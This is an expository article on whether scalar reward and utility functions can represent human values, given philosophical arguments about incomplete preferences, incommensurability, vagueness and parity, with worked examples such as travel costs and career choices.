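# Scalar reward functions and incomplete human preferences: when values can defensibly be put on one scale

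## What a single score assumes about values

A scalar reward function is a rule that gives each outcome, or each step toward an outcome, one real number. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to maximize the total of these numbers. Economists and decision theorists use a similar function, the utility function, which gives one number to each option a person might choose.

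Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so scoring outcomes with a single number assumes that every pair of outcomes can be ranked the same way. Many philosophers and decision theorists doubt this. They hold that human preferences are incomplete, meaning that a person can prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good. If they are right, a single number misdescribes at least some of what people value, and designers need to know where that does harm.

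The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes the most ambitious claim for a single number, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out five axioms about preferences under which the hypothesis holds, without confirming or refuting it. The first axiom is that the preferences rank every pair of options.

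### How a score produces a ranking

Suppose a traveller can cross a city in two ways. Journey A costs $20 and takes 30 minutes, and journey B costs $10 and takes 45 minutes. To put both on one scale, she needs a price for her time. At $v an hour, the full cost of A is 20 + 0.5v dollars and the full cost of B is 10 + 0.75v dollars. The two are equal when her time is worth $40 an hour.

| Value of an hour | Full cost of A | Full cost of B | Better score |
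|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $25 | B |
| $40 | $40 | $40 | tie |
| $60 | $50 | $55 | A |

Here, the utility of a journey is the negative of its full cost, so that higher is better. The traveller can look up the fares and the timetable, but she or someone else has to supply v, and the ranking depends on it.

A reward function reaches the same totals in instalments. At $40 an hour, an agent on journey A would receive −20 for the fare and about −0.67 for each of the 30 minutes, which comes to −40. On journey B it would receive −10 for the fare and −30 for the 45 minutes, again −40. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write the general form as

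U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where ξ is a whole sequence of situations and actions, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. This form is the more restrictive of the two. A utility function can score the whole sequence at once, and so can give weight to a promise kept; a sum of separate rewards picks that up only if the description of each situation carries the relevant history. But both end in one number per sequence, and neither has room for a gap.

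### Completeness, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists define their terms for preference using one relation, A ≽ B, which means "the person finds A at least as preferable as B". For any two options A and B, there are four possible cases, depending on whether A ≽ B holds and whether B ≽ A holds.

| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | What the person has |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | a strict preference for A |
| no | yes | a strict preference for B |
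| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | a preferential gap |

Preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, A is at least as preferable as B (A ≽ B), B ≽ A, or both. They are transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. A utility function u represents a person's preferences when u(A) ≥ u(B) in exactly those cases where A ≽ B. Since the relation ≥ on the real numbers is complete and transitive, any preferences that a score represents must be too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the converse holds for a finite list of options, so every complete and transitive ranking of them can be represented by a utility function.

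Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, which is a judgement that two options are equally good, from a gap, where a person has no preference at all. Someone may be indifferent between an apple and a banana but have a gap between justice and mercy. Giving both options the same number would wrongly treat a gap as indifference. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. If a traveller values her time at exactly $40 an hour and journeys A and B each cost her $40 in fare and time, she is indifferent between them, and a dollar off A's fare makes her prefer A. A traveller with a gap between A and B may well still have no preference after the discount.

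Someone who cannot rank A against B may still be able to rank other options. For example, a journey C costs $30 and takes an hour. It costs more and takes longer than both A and B, so she can put it last even if she has no idea what her time is worth.

People also have gaps in their preferences for different reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts the gaps by what it would take to fill them. Sometimes a person has not worked out her view, and more thought or information would reveal the one answer that was already there. Sometimes several answers are open to her and nothing settles in advance which she will reach. Some gaps may be impossible to fill. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The traveller who is unsure about A and B has most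 likely just not done the calculation. A designer who assigns her $40 an hour does her little wrong if she would have reached that figure herself, but more if she might as easily have reached $25. Often a gap does not need to be filled at all. Someone who prefers one of five objects to all the others, for example, has no reason to rank the other four.

How demanding completeness is depends on the options and on what "prefer" means. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, completeness is more compelling for a set of investment portfolios than for a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Economists' revealed preference theory treats a preference as just a choice or a disposition to choose. The traveller has to choose something, so under this theory her preferences are automatically complete. Most philosophers and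 decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made such a judgement. On this view, seeing the traveller board B does not establish that she ranks it above A, or even level with it.

### Ranking, measuring and sharing a unit

Talk of putting values "on one scale" conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a person can rank the options, whether the differences between the options can be measured, and whether the different values share a unit.

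Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Any three numbers in the right order represent these preferences. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 work as well as 1, 2 and 300, because these numbers, called ordinal utilities, show only the order of the options and not how far apart they are. Their averages are therefore meaningless. For example, if one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average. A reinforcement learning agent maximises an expected total, which is an average over what might happen, so its reward function must represent more than the order of outcomes.

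Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to measure distances between options from a person's preferences between gambles. A measurer offers the holidaymaker a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and looks for the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It scores 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The starting point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, and only the relative distances carry information. The procedure works only if such a chance exists. If she cannot rank Bangkok against a whole range of these lotteries, no single chance determines its score.

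The 0.75 places Bangkok between two other cities but does not settle how much good food makes up for how much rain. That trade-off is a question of a common unit, which the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) separates from the question of ranking in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Pleasure and fairness lack a common unit if no scale exists on which fairness is, say, 20 units more valuable than pleasure. People may still be able to rank them, since they can order things by importance without measuring how far apart they are. Similarly, a traveller who always takes the cheaper journey, and considers travel time only when the fares are equal, can rank every pair of journeys. Yet she has no exchange rate between time and money, because no saving of time, however large, would get her to pay a cent more.

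Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. Chang reserves it for values that lack a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to options when neither is better and they are not equally good, and keeps "incomparable" for the stronger case in which no positive relation of value holds between them. The two differ only if there is some further relation besides better, worse and equally good, which Chang thinks there is. The encyclopedia's usage suits a dispute about ranking better, and values that merely lack a common unit can be described in those words. Unlike a preferential gap, which is a fact about what a person prefers, incommensurability concerns which option is good, or better, regardless of anyone's preferences.

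Comparisons also need to specify the respect in which things are being compared. Chang observes that we can't say whether one stick is greater than another until we add "in length" or "in mass". Similarly, two careers may be incomparable with respect to well-being even though one clearly offers more economic security. Journeys A and B are easy to compare as ways of getting to the office on an ordinary day. But if the slower one passes the hospital where the traveller's father is a patient, the choice involves more than fares and minutes, and a figure of $40 an hour no longer covers everything at stake.

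### When people will commensurate

A traveller who fixes v, the rate at which she trades time for money, commensurates the two values and can then rank journeys by both together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat commensuration as a separate stage of a decision. A person evaluates the options under each value, commensurates the results as far as she can, and then decides. Commensuration may leave some pairs of options unranked. They give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. They conclude that scalar rewards are suitable for AI only where people are willing to commensurate their values, as in travel planning, buying groceries and solving maths homework.

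The word "willing" makes the suitability of a score depend on something people do, much more than on whether values have a common measure in themselves. According to Chang, Aristotle denied that money was a currency for all value but hinted that a stipulated currency might measure goods well enough for "practical purposes". Someone who pays $10 more to arrive 15 minutes sooner only has to accept that rate for the purpose at hand, and need not believe that time and money are fundamentally the same thing. The remaining questions are when a stipulated rate is good enough and who may stipulate it.

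Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can encode only goals that exclude incomparability and incommensurability. This is correct for exact representation, but it leaves open whether a designer may deliberately fill gaps in a person's preferences and use the result as an approximation. Abel et al. ask researchers to know what they give up by using rewards, but don't ask them to stop using them.

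AI has made this old question practical because developers now align large language models by asking people which of two responses is better and fitting a scalar reward to the answers, a method that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as predominant. These people generally have no way to answer that the two responses are incomparable. Forcing an answer does little damage when the person would have been willing to put the two on one scale anyway, so *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is too quick to conclude from the missing option that the procedure is "flawed from the start".

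## Options that seem neither better, worse nor equal

Anyone who believes in gaps has to show that the options are not simply equally good. Philosophers usually use the small-improvement argument, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made prominent in the 1980s using the example of a choice between two careers.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagines someone equally suited to life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. In Chang's version of the example, the clarinet career then improves slightly, with ten dollars more in salary. That makes it a better clarinet career, but it hardly seems enough to make it better than the law. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject the argument, but they reconstruct it clearly from three premises:

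1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The clarinet career with the raise is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with the raise is not better than the legal career.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The clarinet career with the raise would then be better than the law career, which contradicts premise 3, so the original careers are not equally good. Premise 1 already rules out either being better or worse than the other, so none of the three usual relations holds.

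No set of scores can fit all three premises either. Under premise 1, a scorer must give both careers the same score, say 70. Under premise 2, she must give the better-paid clarinet career a higher one, say 70.01. But that is also higher than the lawyer's 70, which contradicts premise 3.

The logic is hard to fault, so critics attack the premises. Premise 2 is safe. Premise 3 has the same support as premise 1. Elson observes of a similar case, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, that someone who had met the altered option first would have judged it neither better nor worse than its rival, just as she judged the original. Raz called the possibility of a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability", but *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) points out that he did not think the mark always appears. Two options might be incommensurable even though any conceivable improvement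 to one would make it better than the other, so the absence of the mark does not prove that they are equal.

Earlier versions of the argument were about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Dorr and colleagues instead say de Sousa was the first to make the argument, as an objection to the completeness axiom of expected utility theory. Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Raz applied it to value in the mid-1980s.

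Researchers can test premises about a person's preferences by slightly improving an option and seeing whether she now prefers it. But her preference doesn't settle which career is better, because she can be mistaken about that.

### Ignorance of a hidden ranking

Perhaps one career really is better and nobody can tell which. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Chang herself raises the worry that when options differ greatly, people may be able to rationally judge only that they are uncertain how the options compare. The philosopher Donald Regan goes further and defends complete comparability, at least for goodness in G. E. Moore's sense.

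The small-improvement argument can also use a small worsening, as in a holiday example from Elson. Katie lives in Sweden and is choosing between a trip to Churchill in Manitoba, to see polar bears, and a cheaper but less exciting trip to the beaches of Florida. Neither seems better overall. Adding 5 kronor (about 50 euro cents) to the price of the Churchill trip does not seem to make it worse than the Florida trip.

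Suppose that Churchill costs 10,000 kronor more than Florida (an invented figure), and that Katie's choice depends only on how much Churchill's extra excitement is worth to her.

| Worth of the extra excitement (kronor) | Churchill or Florida? | Churchill at 5 kronor more, or Florida? |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Florida | Florida |
| 10,000 | equal | Florida |
| 10,005 | Churchill | equal |
| 12,000 | Churchill | Churchill |

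If Katie is merely ignorant, there is a right figure but she does not know what it is. The extra 5 kronor makes a difference only if that figure lies between 10,000 and 10,005. As long as she is unsure by thousands of kronor, she is right not to let the 5 kronor decide her choice. Ignorance would therefore produce the same reaction that the small-improvement argument relies on, so the reaction is not evidence of a gap by itself.

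A score would then be an estimate of a real ranking, and more information could correct it if it were wrong. Katie might talk to people who have made both trips, or find out how she copes with the cold. The encyclopedia's entry adds that the relevant knowledge may be practically impossible to get, so the estimate might never become a good one.

It is harder to say how many cases this explanation covers. A young musician choosing between two careers knows almost nothing about what will make either life go well, and some of her hesitation surely comes from that. But even if she could read a full description of both lives in advance, she might have no answer, and it is not obvious what further fact she would be missing. A defender of hidden rankings has to say that such a fact exists anyway.

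### A vague ranking

Another possibility is that Katie is missing nothing, and the phrase "better holiday" is too vague to pick out one row of the table. "Bald" is vague in this way. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but counting hairs does not settle the cases in between.

Elson traces much of the vagueness in comparisons to vague exchange rates. Baldness depends on the number, thickness and distribution of a man's hairs. If he loses fifty hairs, nobody can say exactly how much thicker the rest must become to leave him as bald as before. So when one man has fewer hairs and another has more but in a narrow ring, it may be indeterminate which is balder. On the vagueness view, the two holidays are a borderline case of the same kind.

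Philosophers call each acceptable way of making a vague word precise a "sharpening". On one standard theory, a statement is definitely true if it holds on every sharpening, definitely false if it fails on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. If each row of Katie's table is treated as a sharpening of "better", then "Churchill is better than Florida" is indeterminate, because it holds in some rows and fails in others. "One of them is better, or they are equal" is definitely true, because it holds in every row.

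The small-improvement argument now fails because it requires Churchill to be neither better nor worse than Florida at both prices. This holds at the original price in the 10,000 row and at the higher price in the 10,005 row, but no row has it at both. Dorr and colleagues give essentially this diagnosis. They say that no single premise is definitely false, but the conjunction of the premises is. They suggest that people accept each premise because they hear "not better" as "not definitely better". Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, likewise concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vagueness.

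Chang replies that choosing between law and music feels different from deciding whether a borderline case counts as bald. Once someone settles the borderline case by stipulation, nothing remains to argue about. If she settles the career choice by picking a weighting, which career is better still seems to be an open question, and people who answer it differently really disagree.

Dorr and colleagues reply by describing a long series of careers, each very slightly better than the one before. The first career is not good and the last one is, but no single step seems to go from a career that is not good to one that is. This pattern is typical of vagueness. Yet people feel no freer to stipulate where good careers begin than to stipulate whether a career in law is better than one as a clarinettist. Reluctance to stipulate therefore does not show that a comparison is free of vagueness, though vagueness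 may not be the whole explanation.

If the ranking of such options is vague, a score is one way of making it precise. A designer who values the excitement of Churchill at 9,000 kronor has made no mistake, but the figure is a choice that further research would not improve. Elson describes a hiring committee whose form gives research, teaching and administrative experience equal space, so that research counts for exactly one third of a candidate's merit. He says such precise weights are often arbitrary. They do no harm when every reasonable weighting picks the same candidate, but otherwise the layout of the form determines who is chosen.

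### Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no gaps

The philosopher John Broome made the stronger claim that vagueness and incommensurability cannot exist together. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. The same applies to any other comparative, such as "heavier".

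Suppose we compare one clarinet career with a series of legal careers that range from wretched to splendid. The worst legal careers are worse than the clarinet career, and the best are better. On Raz's view, some in between are incommensurable with it, meaning that neither career is better and they are not equal. The upper edge of this zone should be vague, so for a legal career at that edge, it is indeterminate whether it is better than the clarinet career or incommensurable with it.

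The clarinet career is definitely not better than this edge career. If it were, it would also be better than the poorer legal careers inside the zone, and by assumption it is not. The collapsing principle then implies that the edge career is better than the clarinet career, but we assumed that this was indeterminate. So the zone cannot have a vague edge. Since a sharp edge is hard to believe in, Broome concluded that there is no zone.

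Most of the later debate has been about the collapsing principle, and the counterexamples to it are strong. Erik Carlson imagines two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equally good in every respect that clearly counts, except that Alf is also the better speaker. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. If so, Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, and the collapsing principle rules out this combination.

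Broome replies that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value. His reply does not apply to a second example, from Dorr and colleagues, which is about weight rather than value. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at some point it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. At that point, the statue's original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it is indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than its original bronze.

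Rabinowicz finds Carlson's examples convincing. He adds that Broome's argument, even if it worked, would rule out only definite incommensurability, so two options could still be incommensurable without being definitely so.

The vagueness view can be defended without Broome's argument. Elson rejects the collapsing principle and defends the view as the simpler one. Evaluative words are vague anyway, so anyone who posits a further kind of relation between options has to show what vagueness fails to explain. This shifts the burden of proof but does not rule out gaps. The view also faces the difficulty that some borderline comparisons, such as that of Alf and Beth, do not look at all like a hard choice between two careers.

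### The argument from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues also argue directly that gaps are impossible. They claim that any comparative in a natural language obeys a rule of comparability: if two things can be assessed for a quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. They grant that a number is not as blue as anything, but the rule does not apply to it because a number cannot be assessed for blueness. Two careers can both be assessed as careers, so they conclude that one must be at least as good as the other.

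Their first evidence is that people infer without hesitation from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. If the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Nobody makes the parallel mistake with a relation that can fail to hold in either direction, such as inferring from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

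Someone who believes that some options are incomparable could reply that speakers who compare two papers assume the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the remark that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus for the course. The remark sounds perfectly acceptable from someone who doesn't know whether the papers are comparable, which suggests that speakers can make it without assuming that they are.

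A second argument starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. We can arrange possible clarinet careers in a row, each paying ten dollars a year more than the last and otherwise alike. If Raz's example works at one salary, a similar one should work at every salary, so for each pair of neighbours there should be a legal career that is incomparable with both. Somewhere in the row, a clarinet career that is not good stands next to one that is. The legal career matched with that pair is either good, and so better than the lower-paid clarinet career, or not good, and so worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

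A defender of gaps gains little by claiming that they never occur at the boundary between good careers and the rest, because the same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good". She would have to exclude gaps at many more places, without any independent reason. She could instead deny that a barely good career must be better than every career that just misses being good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) defends the possibility of gaps against this second family of arguments. Denying the principle is less strange than it sounds, since most people who find it obvious are probably thinking of clearly good and clearly bad careers. Dorr and colleagues answer that the general statement, "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy", sounds just as compelling when we have no particular people in mind.

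They also object that the small-improvement argument proves too much. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to reply that one more term as a teaching assistant would have put one of them ahead. Ordinary judgements of equality are often coarse, and on this account the argument applies a coarse standard in premise 1 and a fine one in premise 2.

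In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl apply comparability to preference and conclude that everyone's preferences are complete. Even then, a designer still would not know the right number, because they explain the hard cases as vagueness, and a score would again be one sharpening among many. They also allow that theorists can define technical relations that have gaps. "Definitely prefers" is one, because Katie may neither definitely prefer Churchill, nor definitely prefer Florida, nor be definitely indifferent. That relation matters to anyone who wants to know which rankings Katie would stand behind, even if preference itself is complete.

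### Incomparability, parity and rough equality

Philosophers who accept all three premises of the small-improvement argument disagree about what follows. Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. If he is right, any score would misrepresent them, because it must place the law above the clarinet, below it or level with it, and none of those relations holds. Better evidence or more precise language would not help. Chang sees incomparability mainly as a threat to rational choice. Many philosophers think that nothing could justify picking one career over the other if the two cannot be compared in the respects that matter.

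Raz's step from "neither better, worse nor equal" to "incomparable" assumes that these three relations are the only ways two options can compare. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) rejects this assumption and proposes a fourth relation, parity. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, yet they still seem comparable.

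To show that they are comparable, she uses the chaining argument:

1. Imagine a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart.
2. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, because he is more creative.
3. A small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
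4. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo.

If Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo but neither better, worse nor equal, a fourth relation must hold between them.

In the paradox of the heap, removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, so removing grains one at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" just as the paradox exploits the vagueness of "heap". Chang had foreseen this objection and maintains that "is comparable with" is not vague. But if the phrase is precise, someone who believes in incomparability can say that comparability stops at some exact sculptor, and has no reason to accept step 3.

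*Parity and comparability* raises the related objection that assuming step 3 may beg the question against incomparability. Boot holds that the step is false and that its failure supports Raz. These objections leave the chaining argument weak, but they do not show that parity is incoherent. According to the encyclopedia, Carlson has formally defined parity in terms of the three standard relations.

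Options that are on a par are comparable, but single numbers still cannot represent how they compare, because one number must be greater than, less than or equal to another. Chang says that parity becomes possible once people stop modelling comparisons of value on comparisons of numbers. Giving each option a range of numbers does not solve the problem either. Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that ranges are incompatible with parity, and an example with four careers shows the difficulty.

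The clarinet career and the legal career can each come with or without a raise. The raise makes each career better, but both versions of the clarinet career are on a par with both versions of the legal one. Suppose that one option is better than another when its whole range of values is higher, and that options on a par have overlapping ranges. The plain legal career must then overlap the better-paid clarinet career, whose whole range is above that of the plain clarinet career. The top of the plain legal career's range is therefore also above the plain clarinet career's range. Since the better-paid legal career lies entirely above the plain legal one, it counts as better than the plain clarinet career, although the two were supposed to be on a par.

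James Griffin and Derek Parfit had earlier proposed that such options are "roughly equal". In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit later called this evaluative imprecision, and insisted that it doesn't come from vague concepts or missing knowledge.

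The encyclopedia's entry calls this imprecision elusive, and what a score would represent depends on how one understands it. On Chang's reading, as the entry reports it, one writer is in fact better, but by no exact amount. Scores would then rank the writers correctly, if the judges know the order, but the gap between two scores would suggest a precision that does not exist. If rough equality is instead a separate relation, scores fail as they do for parity. Judges who gave the First Poet and the Novelist 70 each, and the Second Poet 71, would award the Second Poet the prize because of a difference that, on Parfit's view, does not make a poet better than a novelist.

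### Permitted and required preferences

Rabinowicz analyses several of these relations in terms of fitting preferences. One option is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it. Two options are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them. Two options are on a par if a person is permitted to prefer either one.

He gives an example with three permitted orderings, which carries over to the careers:

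| Permitted ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clarinet with raise | clarinet | law |
| B | law | clarinet with raise | clarinet |
| C | clarinet with raise | clarinet and law (tied) | |

The clarinet career with the raise ranks above the one without it in every ordering, so it is better. The law career ranks above both clarinet careers in one ordering and below both in another, so it is on a par with each. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true, even though no ordering in the table contains a gap. Rabinowicz also allows permitted orderings to contain gaps. At least one of the four possible attitudes to a pair (preference either way, indifference or a gap) must be permitted, so there are fifteen possible combinations, each of which is a basic relation of value.

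Rabinowicz treats preferences as dispositions to choose for reasons, not as judgements that one option is better. His account depends on this distinction because someone who knows that two careers are on a par knows that neither is better, and could not properly judge otherwise. When a person with a gap in their preferences has to choose, the conflict of reasons remains unresolved.

Dorr and colleagues find one implication of the analysis unacceptable. If people may either prefer the first of two options or be indifferent, but may not have any other attitude, the analysis implies that the first is at least as good as the second and the second is not at least as good as the first. Yet the first still does not count as better, because nobody has to prefer it. Rabinowicz himself worries that his account derives the transitivity of "better" from a requirement on preferences, when the word's meaning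 alone should make it true.

On this account, a score for the careers can represent one permitted ordering. A score that represents ordering A accurately describes someone who holds that ordering, which is a perfectly good basis for her choices. If a designer applies the same score to someone who holds ordering B, it replaces her preference with one she was free to have but doesn't. The designer then misrepresents her preferences without making any error about which career is better.

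Rabinowicz reserves "incomparable" for pairs of options where the only permitted attitude is a gap, meaning neither preference nor indifference. He is unsure whether any real pair that falls under the same value is incomparable in this sense. His most promising candidate is the choice facing the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her children to save. Arguably, she ought neither to prefer saving one child nor to be indifferent. If so, scoring the two outcomes, even equally, would express an attitude she ought not to have.

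## Why people refuse some trades between values

A person who cannot rank two careers has usually tried to compare them. But if a stranger offers her a million dollars to end a friendship, she will probably refuse without weighing the two, and she may resent the offer. Some philosophers take refusals like this as evidence that friendship and money have no ranking. If they are right, preferences can be incomplete for a reason separate from the small-improvement argument.

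### Several values in one ranking

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty and equality, which do not reduce to one another or to a single value. Isaiah Berlin is its best-known defender. Pluralism makes gaps in a ranking easy to imagine, since a policy that promotes liberty and one that promotes equality seem to have no common measure, but it does not imply them. The traveller cares about both time and money and can still rank her journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that gaps may not require pluralism either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so even someone who values only pleasure might be unable to rank two of them.

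People can also combine much graver values. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people for the morally right way to end a war. Bombing civilians would force an early surrender and save soldiers, while conventional fighting would spare the civilians. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die if no civilians did, and every four civilians killed would save six soldiers, up to 4 million civilians. Participants answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered them again with a different account of who had willingly taken part in the war.

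Of these participants, 71% compromised at least once, sacrificing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. When neither side's victims were willing, 59% of the compromisers made all 21 choices without contradicting themselves. Random answers typically produced 61 contradictions. The average answers in this condition fit a single function, roughly

v = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions.

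| Solution | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare every civilian | 4 million | 0 | 1.56 |
| Compromise | 2 million | 3 million | 2.19 |
| Save every soldier | 0 | 6 million | 1.53 |

The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose rival theory the study tested, objected that his theory also allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that his theory cannot explain compromises this consistent. Consistency does not prove that nobody had a gap in their preferences, because participants had to pick an option, and someone with no preference could choose a weighting for the study and apply it throughout. But people who held two values could clearly still rank options by both.

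### Raz on what it takes to have a friend

Raz notes that most people would indignantly refuse a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, yet many accept a better-paid job far from those they love, and nobody finds that shocking. He infers that people object to the direct exchange because of what it symbolises. On his account, the refusal expresses a judgement that companionship and money are incomparable, and only people who make that judgement are capable of companionship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the lack of a ranking is part of what makes the good what it is. According to Raz, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends makes no mistake, but he is unable to have friends.

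People refuse to give up a friend for money, and they also refuse to buy a friend. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs Raz's argument that the second refusal is a reason to reject a simpler explanation of the first, that people think friendship is better than money. If they thought so, they would happily give up money to buy a friend.

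But a complete ranking can produce both refusals. Raz himself mentions one that puts avoiding a direct exchange first, having friendship second and having money third. It gives four outcomes, to which we can attach scores:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Has a friend, no exchange | 4 |
| Has money, no exchange | 3 |
| Has a friend, bought with money | 2 |
| Has money, received for a friend | 1 |

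Someone who has a friend refuses to trade the friend for money (4 against 1), and someone who has money refuses to buy a friend with it (3 against 2). A designer would be wrong to score the friend and the money without considering how the person got them.

Raz grants that such rankings fit people's choices but denies that they capture "people's actual valuations". He thinks that anyone who ranks friendship above money must condemn people who pursue money instead as acting against reason, and most of us do not condemn them. Chang replies that sometimes we should. A person who has the necessities of life but no friends, and could acquire friends as easily as luxuries, makes a mistake if she chooses the luxuries. Chang also suspects that people refuse to buy friends partly because it is impossible. She argues that if God offered a lonely yacht owner a shared history with a friend in exchange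 for the yacht, the owner ought to accept.

Her best objection is that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship and money are incomparable, neither can measure the other, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a high regard for friendship in particular. When people call a pianist's performance "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than the rest. And judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar surely does not disqualify anyone from being a friend. These objections defeat the claim that friends must believe in incomparability, but not Raz's more modest observation that a person who would take the money is not much of a friend.

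### Anderson on different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She holds that calling something good means, roughly, that it is rational to value it, and that people value things through different attitudes, such as love, respect and awe. A person's love for her mother differs in kind, not just in amount, from her love for her friends. As a pragmatist, Anderson also holds that a value judgement with no practical function has no truth value. If there is no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods, it is neither true nor false that one is better or that they are equal, so a score comparing them could be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

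Anderson describes three ways in which a comparison can lack a good reason, and Chang answers each. One is that the comparison is pointless, such as a ranking of every work of art ever made. Chang replies that a comparison that looks silly in the abstract can matter in a particular choice. The judge of a youth art contest may have to compare a bad poem with some subway graffiti, and a charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concerto and a Picasso exhibition. If such a situation is possible for every pair of goods, Anderson's principle never makes any two goods incomparable. This reply only partly succeeds, because Anderson could accept that the contest gives the judge a reason to compare two entries for a prize without granting that the works can be ranked in overall value. Her view would then permit scores for a specific purpose, which matters for the defence of scalar rewards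 in narrow decisions.

Anderson also argues that it sometimes makes sense to leave a choice to whim or mood, as on a free Sunday afternoon. Chang agrees that a diner may pick between chocolate cake and passion fruit mousse on a whim, but they may still have good reason to compare the desserts' nutritional content. Even if Anderson were right about such cases, incomparability would matter least there, because nobody needs a reason to choose.

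The most interesting ground is that goods can play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them is incoherent. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says that she should ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend, and should not place both on a common scale and pick the weightier. Chang answers that Anderson has loaded the idea of comparison with claims that do not follow from it:

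- that comparable goods share a unit of value;
- that comparing them means finding which has the larger amount of some value;
- that a rational person must maximise that value;
- that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

A friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum, even though no unit measures both. A Monet is better than a child's finger painting because of its quality. People can also compare options and then settle for one that is good enough.

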